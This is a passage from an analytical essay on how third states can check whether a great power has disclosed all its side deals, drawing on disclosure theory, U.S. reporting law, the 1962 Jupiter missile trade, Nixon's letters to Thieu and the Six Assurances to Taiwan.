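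Doubts about whether disclosure is complete hurt honest senders too. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, study a sender who publicly commits to one test but can privately run more and report only the results it likes. If the receiver is unsure enough how many extra tests the sender can run, and the sender could gain by choosing among the results, the sender does worse than if it could bind itself to the public test alone. A great power that opens one archive to its ally may face a similar problem, because the ally doesn't know how many other archives there are.

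When a seller cannot prove a product's quality but buyers will later see whether it breaks down, the seller can offer a warranty instead of proof. Grossman shows that buyers should take anything less than a full warranty as a sign of poor quality. A great power could similarly agree that if another text ever comes to light, the third state may drop an obligation the great power values. An honest power would expect to lose nothing by this. But the warranty is a form of tying hands, so it deters a side deal only if exposure is likely enough and the penalty large enough. Grossman's buyers can also count on the seller to pay, whereas no court can make a great power honor its warranty.

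### Registration and reporting to a legislature

Some international rules discourage secret agreements. Article 102 of the UN Charter requires member states to register every treaty and international agreement with the UN Secretariat, which publishes them. A party to an unregistered agreement cannot invoke it before any UN body, including the International Court of Justice.

This penalty does little to deter a side deal. The agreement is still valid between the two powers, and neither could take it to court anyway without revealing it. The duty applies only to agreements that bind the parties under international law, so they can also avoid it by writing the deal as a non-binding political commitment. The Secretariat publishes what governments send but has no power to search their files for what they have left out.

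The United States has a stricter rule. In 1969 Congress set up a subcommittee to examine American security commitments abroad, and it found base and military aid agreements that the executive had made without telling Congress. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 then required the State Department to send Congress the text of all binding agreements that the president had not submitted to the Senate as treaties. But the executive branch interpreted the Act as excluding non-binding deals. *Amendments to the Case-Zablocki Act Concerning Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* describes this exclusion as a potentially large loophole.

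Congress partly closed this gap in 2022. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), the State Department must now send Congress the texts of binding agreements and "qualifying" non-binding ones every month. A non-binding deal qualifies if it could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on American foreign policy, or if the chair or senior minority member of either foreign affairs committee writes to the Secretary of State about it. The department must also publish most of the texts within 120 days after they take effect. It has treated the memorandum that the United States and Iran signed in Islamabad in June 2026 as a qualifying deal, so the law covers political understandings with an adversary.

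A third state benefits from the Act mostly indirectly. The department does not have to publish texts that contain classified information or deal with certain military matters, which are the ones a nervous ally would most want to read. Members of Congress can still receive these texts, but the ally may then have to rely on legislators who cannot tell it what the texts contain.

A president who wanted to hide a side deal would have several ways around the Act:

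- Non-binding deals made under the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies fall outside the definition. An informal understanding about military exercises might well qualify for this exemption.
- Officials must put the substance of an oral agreement in writing if it is binding. The Act has no clear equivalent for oral deals that are not binding, so two leaders could reach an understanding and leave no text to report.
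- A legislator can ask only about a deal that he or she has heard of. In April 2025 the senior minority member of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee used this power to obtain the terms on which El Salvador was detaining people removed from the United States. The Secretary of State had already announced those arrangements.
- Officials can also simply fail to report a deal, or report it late.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, has examined how often this last problem occurs. GAO's *International Commitments* (2026) covers 311 agreements and non-binding deals that the State Department reported between October 2023 and March 2025. The department reported 90 of them late. Congress heard about one agreement some five months after officials concluded it. GAO estimated that the department met the publication deadline about 53% of the time.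 GAO attributed the delays mostly to slow paperwork and administrative errors, and did not describe any attempt to hide a deal.

Another GAO finding matters more to a third state worried that disclosure is incomplete. The State Department asks other agencies each month for their non-binding deals, but tells them to reply only if they have any. It does not ask them to confirm that they have sent everything or that they have nothing to send. An agency that forgot or hid a deal therefore looks the same as one that has none. This is Dye's problem inside a single government. GAO recommended requiring an answer either way, which would make hiding a deal riskier because an official would have to sign a false statement rather than stay silent.

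Penalties for breaking the rules have been weak. In 1988 and 1989, and again from 2005 to 2007, Congress barred spending on agreements that were reported late, but those bans expired (Congressional Research Service, *International Agreements (Part III)*). The publisher of *Lawfare*, an online publication on national security law, is now suing to enforce the duty to publish. The agreements it wants released allegedly include Middle East defense agreements (Wilczynski 2026, *Lawfare Institute v. United States Department of State*). On August 31, 2026, the judge rejected most of the department's arguments for dismissing the case. If the publisher wins, outsiders may be able to force the release of texts that the Act requires the department to publish, though probably not texts the Act exempts.

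### Asking both parties

A deal has at least two parties, so the third state can ask each of them separately for every text they have agreed and compare what they provide. If one party provides a text that a second leaves out, the second has withheld it.

Suppose a side letter exists and each party has a 30% chance of releasing it, whatever the other does. The third state then has a 51% chance of seeing it, since the chance that both withhold it is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. But two governments that agreed on a secret can easily agree on what to hand over. In 1939, Berlin and Moscow would both have handed over the published treaty and withheld its secret protocol. When both powers want to keep a secret, matching disclosures are therefore weak evidence that nothing is missing.

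The comparison is more useful when the rival wants to split the alliance, because it can do so by revealing what the great power promised. But such a rival may also invent a promise, so the third state should ask for signed copies or other evidence that the rival could not have produced alone. This makes an oral promise especially hard to establish.

Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) find in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that when disclosure is burdensome for senders, a receiver can be worse off with two senders than with one, because each may reveal less when the other reveals more. A third state that asks both powers for documents should therefore make each responsible for a full set, so that neither can leave the work to the other.

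### Disclosure that depends on what the other side will do

A state may have an innocent reason to withhold evidence that would reassure another state, because the other state could also use that evidence to harm it. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) ask what would be possible if each side could make its disclosures depend on the other's commitments. They write mainly about future AI agents that might be able to read each other's code, but illustrate the problem with two countries close to war.

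Suppose one country offers to divide a disputed territory without knowing whether the other country's army is strong or weak. If it thinks weakness is likely enough, it makes an offer that a strong opponent will reject. The strong country could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also learn which of two places is its weak point. Suppose a surprise attack on the right place gains the attacker 2 and an attack on the wrong place loses it 3. Without inspection, the attacker would have to guess and would lose 0.5 on average, so it doesn't attack. After an inspection, it would know where to attack and would be certain to gain 2. The strong country therefore keeps the inspectors out, and the two go to war even though a settlement based on its true strength could have left both better off.

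In DiGiovanni and Clifton's model, each player instead submits a commitment device, a rule that reads the other players' devices and then determines what the player reveals and what it does. The strong country's device could admit the inspectors only if the other country's device rules out a surprise attack and accepts a division that reflects the two armies' true strength. With more players, the rule works as follows:

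1. If every other player has submitted the agreed device, reveal your private information and take the agreed action.
2. If one player has submitted something else, share your information with everyone except that player, and join the others in holding its payoff as low as you can.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that with such devices the players can reach, in equilibrium, any feasible outcome that gives each of them at least what it could expect if the others were punishing it. These outcomes include every efficient one, meaning one that cannot be improved for one player without making another worse off. Françoise Forges had earlier proved a similar theorem for players who can make conditional commitments but cannot verify each other's information. Her theorem also required that the outcome give no player a reason to lie about what it knows. Verified disclosure removes this requirement, which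 no efficient outcome can meet in some bargaining problems.

Conditional promises can be circular, because each side may be waiting for the other to disclose. The paper solves this with programs that simulate one another. Each program has a small probability, ε, of disclosing and cooperating without checking any further. The programs share a source of randomness so that the chain of simulations eventually ends. A player that exploits this can gain at most (1 − ε)⁻² − 1 times the highest payoff in the game, or about 2% of that payoff when ε is 1%.

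The assumptions are demanding because every player must be able to read the others' devices and be certain that those devices will control what the others do. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that neither human institutions nor AI systems can do this today. They suggest that AI agents might one day put copies of themselves into a sealed environment, where the copies could inspect each other's full code and report only what the devices allow. A government cannot open its future decisions to such inspection, so a great power that shows its ally a secret text still has to trust the ally's promise to keep it from others.

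The theorem also shows only that good outcomes are possible. The same game has many equilibria, some of them bad, and the players still have to settle on a good one. The devices also do not solve the problem of completeness. In the model, a player that discloses reveals its exact type, meaning all its private information, and cannot reveal a false one. A secret side letter would be part of the great power's type, so the model assumes that disclosure would show it to the third state.

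## What happened when allies were given only private promises?

Turkey and South Vietnam both depended on what American leaders told them in private. In October 1962 the United States secretly agreed with the Soviet Union to remove American missiles from Turkey, then gave the Turkish government a different reason for removing them. Ten years later, President Richard Nixon promised South Vietnam in writing that he would retaliate if North Vietnam broke the coming peace agreement. His letters were genuine, but the United States never retaliated.

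### The missiles in Turkey

Under a 1959 agreement, Turkey took fifteen Jupiters, which were intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Turkey owned the missiles, American forces kept the warheads, and both governments had to approve a launch. Bernstein (1980), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, describes the Jupiter as a poor weapon because it took hours to fire and a sniper's bullet could disable it. It was useful mainly for striking first, and in a war it would probably have drawn an attack. Turkish governments wanted it anyway, because it was a visible sign of American commitment and gave them some control over nuclear weapons.

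During the Cuban Missile Crisis, the State Department asked Raymond Hare, its ambassador in Ankara, how Turkey would react to a trade of the Jupiter missiles there for the Soviet missiles in Cuba. Hare replied that the Turks would resent the idea "that their interests were being traded off in order to appease an enemy." On October 27 the Soviet Union publicly demanded that the Jupiters leave Turkey, and the Turkish government sharply rejected the exchange.

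The crisis ended the next day, apparently without a trade. At a NATO meeting in Paris in December, the American defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told his Turkish counterpart, İlhami Sancar, that the Jupiters were obsolete and dangerous and should be replaced by Polaris missiles on submarines in the Mediterranean. Sancar answered that this would damage Turkish confidence and leave his country in a condition of "aloneness." According to Burr and Nuti, in *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, the officials planning the next approach agreed to speak of replacing the missiles and avoid the word "withdrawal." They also agreed not to mention their April 1 deadline for removing the Jupiters, because one of them feared that a date would suggest a deal.

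In January 1963 Prime Minister Amintore Fanfani of Italy, which had thirty Jupiters, asked President John F. Kennedy and McNamara whether they had made a trade with the Soviet Union. Fanfani's diary records that both said no. Nine days later Secretary of State Dean Rusk told a Senate subcommittee that the removal had nothing to do with Cuba. American officials mostly explained the removal to Turkey and NATO as part of modernizing the alliance's weapons. Most members of NATO's council learned of the withdrawal from the press.

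Much of what McNamara told Sancar was true. In February 1961, before construction of the Jupiter sites in Turkey began, a congressional committee had recommended using a Polaris submarine instead, and in August 1962 Kennedy had asked what could be done to get the missiles out. But McNamara left out the promise that made their removal urgent. On the evening of October 27, Attorney General Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, had met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Under the terms given by the National Security Archive (2023), the Soviet Union would take its missiles out of Cuba, and the United States would promise not to invade the island and would remove the Jupiters from Turkey in "four or five months." The two men did not discuss the missiles in Italy, but Washington removed those too, to make the Turkish withdrawal less conspicuous.

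Nine American officials knew of the deal, not including Vice President Lyndon Johnson. Turkey could check what McNamara said about the two weapons and watch the submarines arrive, but it could not check why the Americans were in a hurry. Asking other American officials would not have helped. In *Turkish IRBM Trade-Off*, Seymour Weiss (1962) wrote to a State Department colleague on October 30 that, as far as he knew, his superiors had rejected a trade. John McNaughton, the Pentagon lawyer who directed the removal, later said in an oral history that it had nothing to do with the Cuban settlement. McNamara recalled telling him not to ask why he was getting the job.

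The Air Force dismantled the missiles without knowing about the bargain that required it, so a Turkish diplomat who questioned its officers would have heard honest denials. This case limits Yoder and Spaniel's argument that hostile plans are hard to hide because so many people must communicate about them.

The Turks and Italians had only indirect evidence of a deal. Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, visited Rome in January and reported that "almost everyone" he met suspected one. Some pointed to the April 1 date, which they knew despite the planners' caution because McNamara had written that Polaris would be on station by then. In Ankara, Foreign Minister Feridun Erkin told Hare of a "general uneasiness" that things affecting Turkey might be going on without its knowledge. Turkish and Italian diplomats also compared notes on their talks with Washington, but neither side could confirm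 the suspicion.

Italy agreed to the removal within weeks. It received newer short-range missiles, and Kennedy accepted Fanfani's condition that the submarines would not use Italian bases. The removal also suited Fanfani politically, because his coalition relied on Socialists who opposed nuclear weapons in Italy.

Turkey was harder to persuade. Sancar wanted Turkish sailors on the submarines, but Washington refused. American officials instead offered early delivery of F-104G fighter-bombers if Turkey made clear it would give up the Jupiters. They considered diverting planes already assigned to Taiwan, Denmark, Norway and Greece. The Turkish military had the final say, and it was already alarmed by a planned cut in American aid to $120 million. In March the Pentagon sent General Robert Wood to Ankara with authority to offer up to $150 million in equipment for the next fiscal year. Wood also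 agreed that a Polaris submarine would visit the port of Izmir, and Turkish officers gained a role in choosing the missiles' targets.

The USS *Sam Houston* reached Izmir on April 14, 1963. Dismantling of the Jupiter missiles in Turkey began the next day, and the last one came down on April 24. In 1970 İsmet İnönü, who had been prime minister during the crisis, told the Turkish parliament that his government had learned in 1963 of a deal, though it remains unclear how. The Americans who had kept the secret did not fully acknowledge the deal until 1989, when Theodore Sorensen, President Kennedy's former speechwriter, admitted that he had altered Robert Kennedy's memoir to hide it.

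### Did the settlement need the secret?

The best argument for secrecy is that Kennedy had very little time. He believed that work on the Cuban missile sites had to stop within days, and shortly after midnight on October 28 he warned the French and West German leaders that military action might follow in 48 hours. Winning Turkish and NATO consent to an open trade could have taken longer. The Turkish government was a fragile coalition, and one American official warned that it might fall if the United States seemed to be pulling away. Kennedy regretted that the public Soviet demand had taken away his chance to talk privately to the Turks. Failed talks could also have put Turkey in serious danger, since his advisers thought the Soviet Union might respond to an attack on Cuba by attacking Turkey.

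Bernstein doubts that an open trade would have damaged NATO as much as Kennedy's advisers feared. Belgium's ambassador to the alliance privately suggested the exchange two days before Moscow demanded it. Bernstein judges that Canada, Italy, Greece, Denmark and Norway would probably have welcomed it too. West Germany and Britain would have disliked it, but neither was likely to break with Washington. He based these estimates partly on press reports and American officials' guesses. They also apply more to the other allies than to Turkey, whose weapons Kennedy was trading and which clearly opposed the exchange.

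Even if the secret was necessary in October, what American officials told Turkey from December onward is harder to justify, because the Soviet missiles had left Cuba by then. The administration still had a reason for secrecy: it needed Turkish consent to complete its side of the bargain by spring, and an angry Turkish government might have refused. But the United States therefore obtained that consent partly by hiding why it was asking. Once the American missiles were gone from Turkey in April 1963, the secret mainly protected the reputations of Kennedy and his advisers.

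Secrecy weakened Turkey's bargaining position. McNamara told Sancar that "time was of the essence," but the Turkish government did not know about the promise to Moscow. If it had, it would have understood how badly Washington needed its signature and might have held out for the third squadron of F-104s it wanted. Turkey also lost a chance to learn how the United States behaved in a crisis, which it needed to know when deciding how far to rely on Washington in the next one.

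The effect on Turkey's military security is less clear. The Polaris submarines were much harder to destroy than the Jupiters and did not invite an attack on Turkish soil. But General Lauris Norstad, the departing American commander in Europe, opposed the withdrawal because he thought it weakened the West's nuclear forces. Turkey also lost the veto it had held over the use of the Jupiters, because it had none over Polaris. A Turkish government with all the facts might still have accepted the exchange, but American officials did not let it make that choice.

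### Nixon's letters to Thieu

In the autumn of 1972, President Nguyen Van Thieu of South Vietnam resisted a peace agreement that Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, had negotiated with North Vietnam. Thieu objected mainly that the draft would leave North Vietnamese troops in the South. He feared that the war would resume after the Americans went home, with the enemy already inside his country.

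Nixon answered Thieu in a letter of November 14, 1972, now in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Vietnam* correspondence. He said he would ask Hanoi for a clause requiring both sides to send troops home in equal numbers, but warned Thieu not to expect "absolute assurances" on this. He argued that the wording mattered far less than what the United States would do if North Vietnam attacked again. If Hanoi broke the agreement, he wrote, he intended to take "swift and severe retaliatory action."

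Nixon repeated the promise to Thieu several times. In *Text of Letter from President Nixon to President Thieu*, sent before the heavy bombing of North Vietnam began on December 18, Nixon (1972) presented the raids partly as a demonstration of how he would respond to violations. On January 5, 1973, in *Letter from President Nixon to President Nguyen Van Thieu*, he assured Thieu that "we will respond with full force" if North Vietnam violated the settlement. In the middle of that month, in *Backchannel Message From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, Kissinger (1973) relayed a further letter to Saigon, which said that the United States would "react vigorously."

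Nixon may well have meant what he wrote, but he could bomb North Vietnam only while he was president and Congress let him spend money on it. His letters show that he understood this. In November he told Thieu that he needed public support to respond effectively. In early January, the Democratic caucuses in both houses of Congress voted to cut off money for the war. Nixon then used the threat from Congress to press Thieu to sign the agreement. He wrote that if South Vietnam rejected it, Congress and public opinion "would force my hand" and all funds would be cut off. But Nixon would need the same Congress to tolerate a new bombing campaign if the peace broke down.

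Nixon did not show Congress his letters to Thieu. The State Department's *Paris Negotiations Collapse, October 24–December 13, 1972*, lists the November 14 letter as Secret and notes that the American ambassador, Ellsworth Bunker, delivered it to Thieu the next day. The Case-Zablocki Act had been law for less than three months, and a letter in which a president described his "intention" and gave his "personal assurances" could easily fall outside it as a non-binding undertaking.

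Thieu had far better evidence of the American position than Sancar had. He held signed letters and could see the weapons the United States was rushing to his army before the ceasefire. The December bombing showed that Nixon was willing to use force, at least while the war was on. Thieu could also follow the votes in Congress, but he could not find out whether an American president would still be able to act on the letters in two or three years.

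Thieu seems to have wanted more than private assurances. In January 1973, Nixon offered to send his vice president to Saigon to repeat the guarantees in public. On January 22, Bunker (1973) reported in *Backchannel Message From the Ambassador to Vietnam (Bunker)* that Thieu seemed pleased with Nixon's latest letter, especially the offer to state the American position publicly.

The parties signed the agreement on January 27, 1973. That summer Congress barred spending on American combat in Indochina after August 15, and Nixon resigned a year later over the Watergate scandal. When North Vietnam launched its final offensive in 1975, the United States did not strike back. President Gerald Ford's staff prepared a press statement for April 9 to answer questions about secret commitments. In it, they maintained that the private exchanges with Thieu had not differed in substance from Nixon's public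 statements, and that the 1973 law had ruled out a military response. On April 30, the day Saigon fell, a former South Vietnamese minister, Nguyen Tien Hung, released the letters of November 14 and January 5 to the press in Washington.

### A false statement and a promise without authority

Kennedy told Fanfani that there had been no trade. This was false, and evidence of the trade already existed. Turkish officials heard a more careful version, in which most of the claims were true but an omitted fact changed their meaning. In both cases the dispute was about a past event, so records could in principle have settled it.

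But Turkey would have needed records from both powers to establish what they had agreed. Robert Kennedy and Dobrynin made the deal orally and left no signed text. In a memorandum to Rusk dated October 30, 1962, Kennedy wrote that there could be "no quid pro quo" and that time would resolve the Jupiter issue. A Turkish official who read only this American record might have taken it as support for the denials. The essential confirmation came decades later, when Russian archives released Dobrynin's report to Moscow.

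Nixon's promise to Thieu wasn't false when he made it, so no archive in either capital could have shown Thieu that it was. The promise was weak because Nixon lacked the authority to guarantee it. He did not control everything needed to carry it out, and he would not be in office indefinitely. The earlier calculation of exposure and penalty does not cover this problem. Everyone could see in 1975 that the United States had not retaliated, but no penalty could make Nixon act once he was out of office, or give his successor the legal power to do so.

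A third state that receives such a promise therefore needs to ask who else must agree before anyone can keep it. In Thieu's case, Congress had to agree. A treaty approved by the Senate, or a law authorizing retaliation in advance, would have strengthened the promise, although a later Congress could still have refused to fund it. Taiwan has had to ask a similar question about the Six Assurances, which the Reagan administration gave it in 1982.

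### Would disclosure at the time have changed the outcome?

If Kennedy had told Turkey about the trade on October 27, the United States would probably still have removed the Jupiters. American forces held the warheads, so the United States could have made the missiles useless without Turkish consent. It would have lost trust by doing so, and a public quarrel with Ankara during those two days might have endangered the settlement with Moscow.

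Disclosure in December would have carried less risk. The Soviet missiles had left Cuba by then, so Turkey could no longer have disrupted their removal, though it could have delayed the withdrawal of the American missiles from Turkey. Turkey would most likely have asked for more aircraft or aid and then given up the missiles somewhat later. Kennedy might also have confided in one or two Turkish leaders, at the risk of a leak. The United States gave Turkey planes and aid in return for its cooperation anyway, and the secrecy did not prevent the uneasiness that Erkin described.

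Disclosure would have helped South Vietnam most before it signed the agreement in January 1973. If Nixon had sent his letters to Congress and asked it to endorse them, Congress would very likely have refused, given the caucus votes that month. Thieu would have known that he could not count on American bombers, and he could have planned his defense accordingly. But he would still have faced much the same choice about the agreement, because Nixon had told him in December that he would go ahead alone if he had to, and South Vietnam could not fight for long without American money and supplies.

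Publication might also have made members of Congress more reluctant to ban combat spending later that year, because they would have knowingly overridden a president's written promise. The Ford administration's statement gives some reason to doubt this, because if Nixon had said much the same in public, Congress passed the ban knowing roughly what he had promised. But Ford's staff had an obvious interest in denying secret commitments, and "full force" is stronger than "react vigorously." Still, Nixon's public warnings had given Congress fair notice that he meant to enforce the agreement.

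Publishing the letters could even have hurt Thieu by provoking Congress to pass the ban sooner. He would mainly have gained knowledge, and perhaps time to prepare. Nixon needed support in Congress to keep the promise, but he did not have it, and disclosure alone would not have created it.

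## What did publishing the Six Assurances change for Taiwan?

The United States privately gave Taiwan the Six Assurances in July 1982, while President Ronald Reagan's diplomats were negotiating with China about American arms sales to the island. It let Taiwan publish a reworded version five weeks later and declassified the original in 2020. The assurances were therefore public in 2026, when President Donald Trump discussed arms sales to Taiwan with China's leader, Xi Jinping, and held back a $14 billion package.

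### The communiqué that Taiwan feared

On January 1, 1979, the United States opened diplomatic relations with the People's Republic of China and ended them with the government in Taipei. Some members of Congress called this a betrayal, and that April Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act, which commits the United States to supply the arms Taiwan needs to defend itself. China objected to the sales. According to the Global Taiwan Institute's *Reagan’s Memo and its Prequel on Arms Sales to Taiwan*, Beijing began pressing in the fall of 1981 for a new communiqué and an end date for them.

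Taiwan's government was not part of these talks and learned of them partly from the press. In February 1982 a newspaper in Taiwan reported that Secretary of State Alexander Haig had suggested limiting arms sales if China followed a peaceful policy. Taiwan's leaders asked for an explanation from James Lilley, who directed the American Institute in Taiwan, the unofficial US office in Taipei. Lilley asked Washington for guidance, and the State Department sent him a message with assurances about Taiwan's legitimate defense needs. When that message reached the White House, Reagan wrote a note to his national security adviser: "We keep our promises to Taiwan—period."

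In the communiqué that the United States and China issued on August 17, 1982, China affirmed a "fundamental policy" of striving for peaceful reunification with Taiwan. With this in mind, the United States stated that it did not seek a long-term policy of selling arms to Taiwan. It said it would not sell more or better weapons than it had since 1979, and that it intended to reduce its sales gradually until there was "a final resolution."

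Taiwan had good reason to worry about this text. The limit on arms sales applied regardless of how strong China's forces might become, and "final resolution" could easily mean an end to the sales. The communiqué also left unclear whether the United States would still be committed to reductions if China turned hostile.

### What Washington told Taipei in July

On July 10 Lawrence Eagleburger, the under secretary of state, had cabled Lilley talking points, which Lilley delivered to President Chiang Ching-kuo four days later. The cable, now published by the American Institute in Taiwan, contains much more than the six assurances. Lilley told Chiang what the United States was offering Beijing and that any agreement would be public. He also said that Washington would watch China's military and brief Taiwan on what it learned, and that a more hostile China would "invalidate any understanding" on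 arms.

Eagleburger also offered signals that required more of the United States. It would hold a conference on Taiwan's defense needs, ask Congress to extend joint production of the F-5E fighter, and deliver the first 23 of 66 F-104G fighters it was buying from West Germany. In return, he asked Chiang to keep everything he had heard as secret as possible.

Turkey had received nothing like this in 1962. Chiang knew the American offer in advance, so he could compare it with the communiqué when it came out. He would have found that the wording had moved toward Beijing. In July the United States was offering to state an "expectation" of a gradual reduction in arms sales, but in August it said that it "intends" to reduce them. The communiqué also said that the United States did not seek a long-term policy of arms sales, which the talking points had not mentioned. Neither change contradicted an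 assurance, but a third state that learns its protector's position in the middle of a negotiation cannot assume that the position will stay the same.

### Six items in three versions

Taiwan asked permission to publish the assurances. On August 17 Secretary of State George Shultz sent Lilley a reworded text, which Taiwan was to present as its own understanding of the American position, with "no linkage to President Reagan." The same day, Assistant Secretary of State John Holdridge included the six points in his Senate testimony. He did not call them assurances or reveal that the president had offered them to Chiang. The Congressional Research Service's *President Reagan’s Six Assurances to Taiwan* (2026) gives all three versions, which the table shortens.

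| Subject | July 10 cable, for Chiang | August 17 text, for Taiwan to publish | Holdridge's testimony |
|---|---|---|---|
| A date for ending arms sales | "have not agreed" to set one | "has not agreed" to set one | "did not agree" to set one |
| Consulting Beijing on arms sales | "have not agreed" to do so beforehand | "has not agreed" to do so | The communiqué does not imply that "we have agreed" to do so beforehand |
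| Mediating between Taipei and Beijing | "have not agreed" on any role | "will not play" any role | "see no mediation role" |
| Revising the Taiwan Relations Act | "have not agreed" to | "has not agreed" to | "have no plans" to seek this |
| Sovereignty over Taiwan | "have not agreed to take any position" | "has not altered its position" | "no change" in position |
| Pressing Taiwan to negotiate with Beijing | "will never do so" | "will not exert pressure" | Will not "attempt to exert pressure" |

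In the July cable, five of the six items state what the United States had not agreed to. Only the pledge never to press Taiwan into negotiations is about future conduct. Shultz's text also made the item on mediation a promise. The Congressional Research Service counts a third forward-looking item in Holdridge's testimony, the statement that there were no plans to revise the Act, though this did not rule out making such plans later.

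The tense matters most for arms sales. A government that "has not agreed to consult" Beijing can still choose to consult it. In 1982 Taiwan needed to know whether China had won a say over future sales, and the sentence answered that question. Many people have since read it as a promise never to discuss the sales with China in advance. Similarly, a president who has not agreed to a date for ending arms sales could still decide to end them.

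The published wording on sovereignty was vaguer than the private wording. Chiang learned that the United States had not agreed to take any position, while readers of Shultz's text learned only that the U.S. position had not changed. Shultz told Lilley to explain, if asked, that Washington always used this phrase in public.

### What the releases of 2019 and 2020 settled

The two cables remained secret for nearly 38 years. During that time Holdridge's testimony was the only official American text in public, and readers had to pick the assurances out of it themselves. Some sources claimed that the United States had promised never to "formally recognize Chinese sovereignty over Taiwan," and House members cited this supposed assurance in resolutions introduced in seven Congresses. Trump's first administration declassified the cables in 2020. They confirmed most of what Taiwan's supporters believed,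 but the promise about sovereignty is missing from all three official versions of the assurances.

The administration had already released a memorandum that Reagan signed on the day of the communiqué. In it, he told Shultz and Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger that any reduction in arms sales was "conditioned absolutely" on China's commitment to a peaceful solution. He called this link "a permanent imperative of US foreign policy." The arms were to depend entirely on the threat from China, and the United States would maintain Taiwan's defensive strength relative to China's.

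Lilley and others had described the memorandum years earlier, but skeptics asked why the National Security Council could not produce it. John Bolton declassified it on August 30, 2019, as one of his last acts as national security adviser, and in September the council decided to release it in full. Shortly before the declassification, China had said that a sale of F-16V fighters to Taiwan violated the communiqué. The memorandum let Washington show how Reagan had understood the communiqué from the start.

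These papers are good evidence of what the United States had agreed in 1982. Reagan secretly gave his own secretaries much the same account that Chiang had received, and Eagleburger's instructions to Lilley, which were not meant for Chiang, also rule out a final date. But one government's files can mislead, as Robert Kennedy's memorandum of October 1962 did, and released papers cannot prove that nothing is missing. China's 2019 complaint adds a little evidence, because it relied on the public communiqué, which suggests that China had no secret American promise to cite.

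The memorandum did less to control officials' actions. According to a Global Taiwan Institute author who used to report on the arms sales for Congress, the executive branch calculated annual "buckets" of sales to show a decline each year from the early 1980s to 2001. From 2008, members of Congress complained that presidents were freezing sales and then releasing them in packages.

### The Taiwan Relations Act

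The Taiwan Relations Act is a law, so a president cannot withdraw it as he could a predecessor's assurance. Under the Act, the United States "will make available" the defensive arms that Taiwan needs and must maintain the capacity to resist the use of force against the island, but it does not have to use that capacity. Successive US governments have left open whether they would fight for Taiwan, although President Joe Biden repeatedly said that he would.

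The Act also allows delay because it sets no deadline for any sale. Senator Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Armed Services Committee, argues in The Straits Times' *US security commitments to Taiwan must be upheld* that decisions should rest on a joint assessment of military necessity by Congress and the administration. On his reading, a president could turn down a sale because Taiwan does not need the weapons, but not because China has offered to buy more soybeans. A president could still delay a sale by keeping it under review, since that is not a refusal.

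### The package that waited

Trump approved $11 billion in arms for Taiwan in December 2025. Congress had given preliminary approval to a second package, worth about $14 billion and including Patriot missiles and an air defense radar, but Trump still had to approve it.

Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026. Afterward he said of the package, "I may do it. I may not do it," and called it "a very good negotiating chip." When reporters asked about discussing arms sales with Xi, he said "1982 is a long way" and asked whether an agreement signed that year meant he should refuse to talk. The Straits Times' *Trump-Xi summit leaves trail of doubts over US support for Taiwan* took this as a sign that the assurances were no longer in force. The assurances were talking points for a meeting, not the signed agreement Trump described, but he plainly did not feel bound by them. On May 22, Blanchard and Lee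 (2026) reported in *Taiwan says it has not been told by US of arms sales delays* that Taipei had heard nothing from Washington about a delay.

The State Department took a different line. On June 25 Michael DeSombre, its senior official for East Asia, told a House subcommittee that the Six Assurances still guided American policy. According to IANS's *US reaffirms Taiwan policy, arms review on*, he said China raised arms sales at almost every meeting and that this was "not in any way a deviation" from the assurances. Global Times' *US diplomat claims Taiwan arms sale does not ‘hinge on China’* reports that he replied "Correct" when a member asked him to confirm that the decision did not depend on talks with Beijing.

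DeSombre's first answer fits the 1982 wording, since listening to China's objections differs from agreeing to consult it. His second answer is hard to reconcile with Trump's description of the sale as a negotiating chip. DeSombre also testified that the president would make the decision, so Taiwan had more reason to rely on what the president had said.

Xi came to Washington in late September. The White House fact sheet on the visit covers tariff relief on $30 billion of goods in each direction, Chinese purchases of American coal and a new dialogue on advanced AI. The Tribune's *US, China agree on favourable tariff for $30 bn non-sensitive goods* (2026) lists its contents in detail, including toys and children's car seats. The fact sheet does not mention Taiwan, but China's account does, as Focus Taiwan's *White House fact sheet omits Taiwan in Xi-Trump talks* (2026) pointed out. Trump said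 only that Xi understood his position.

The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. China's foreign ministry reported that Trump had repeated that the United States does not support Taiwan's independence. The White House had not published its own account when Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* appeared, so Taiwan was relying on China's account of what Trump had said. On December 4, reporters at the Reagan Library asked Trump about the arms package, and he said "we will make a decision," according to *140億美元對台軍售 川普：會做出決定*, a report by Taiwan's UDN.

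### Reading the silence

After the May summit, an analyst at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, argued reassuringly that if Trump had made concessions on Taiwan, Beijing would have been "trumpeting them everywhere." This applies the logic of unraveling to the rival, which would want to publish anything that made American support look weaker.

The argument is fairly strong on diplomatic wording. Xi wanted Trump to say that the United States "opposes" Taiwan's independence, and China would have gained by announcing such a change at once. But in September China reported that Xi was still asking for it, and its November report used the old wording. The argument is weaker on arms, because China might prefer to keep quiet about a promise to delay the arms package. Announcing it could provoke Congress into forcing a decision.

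Some of America's allies feared a quiet deal over Taiwan. Before the September summit, two senior lawmakers in Japan's ruling party said their country's biggest fear was that Trump would soften the American position on Taiwan in return for Chinese purchases he could present to voters before the midterm elections (The Straits Times, *US allies fret over how Trump might play his Taiwan hand*, 2026). Anyone who shared this fear could see the fact sheet's omission as a sign that Trump had something to hide.

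But the White House had innocent reasons to leave Taiwan out. A list of outcomes would not mention a subject on which there was no outcome. The American accounts of the May summit had also omitted Taiwan, even though Trump told reporters that he and Xi had "talked the whole night" about it. The administration was therefore in the habit of leaving Taiwan out, and we can infer little about the September meeting from its doing so again.

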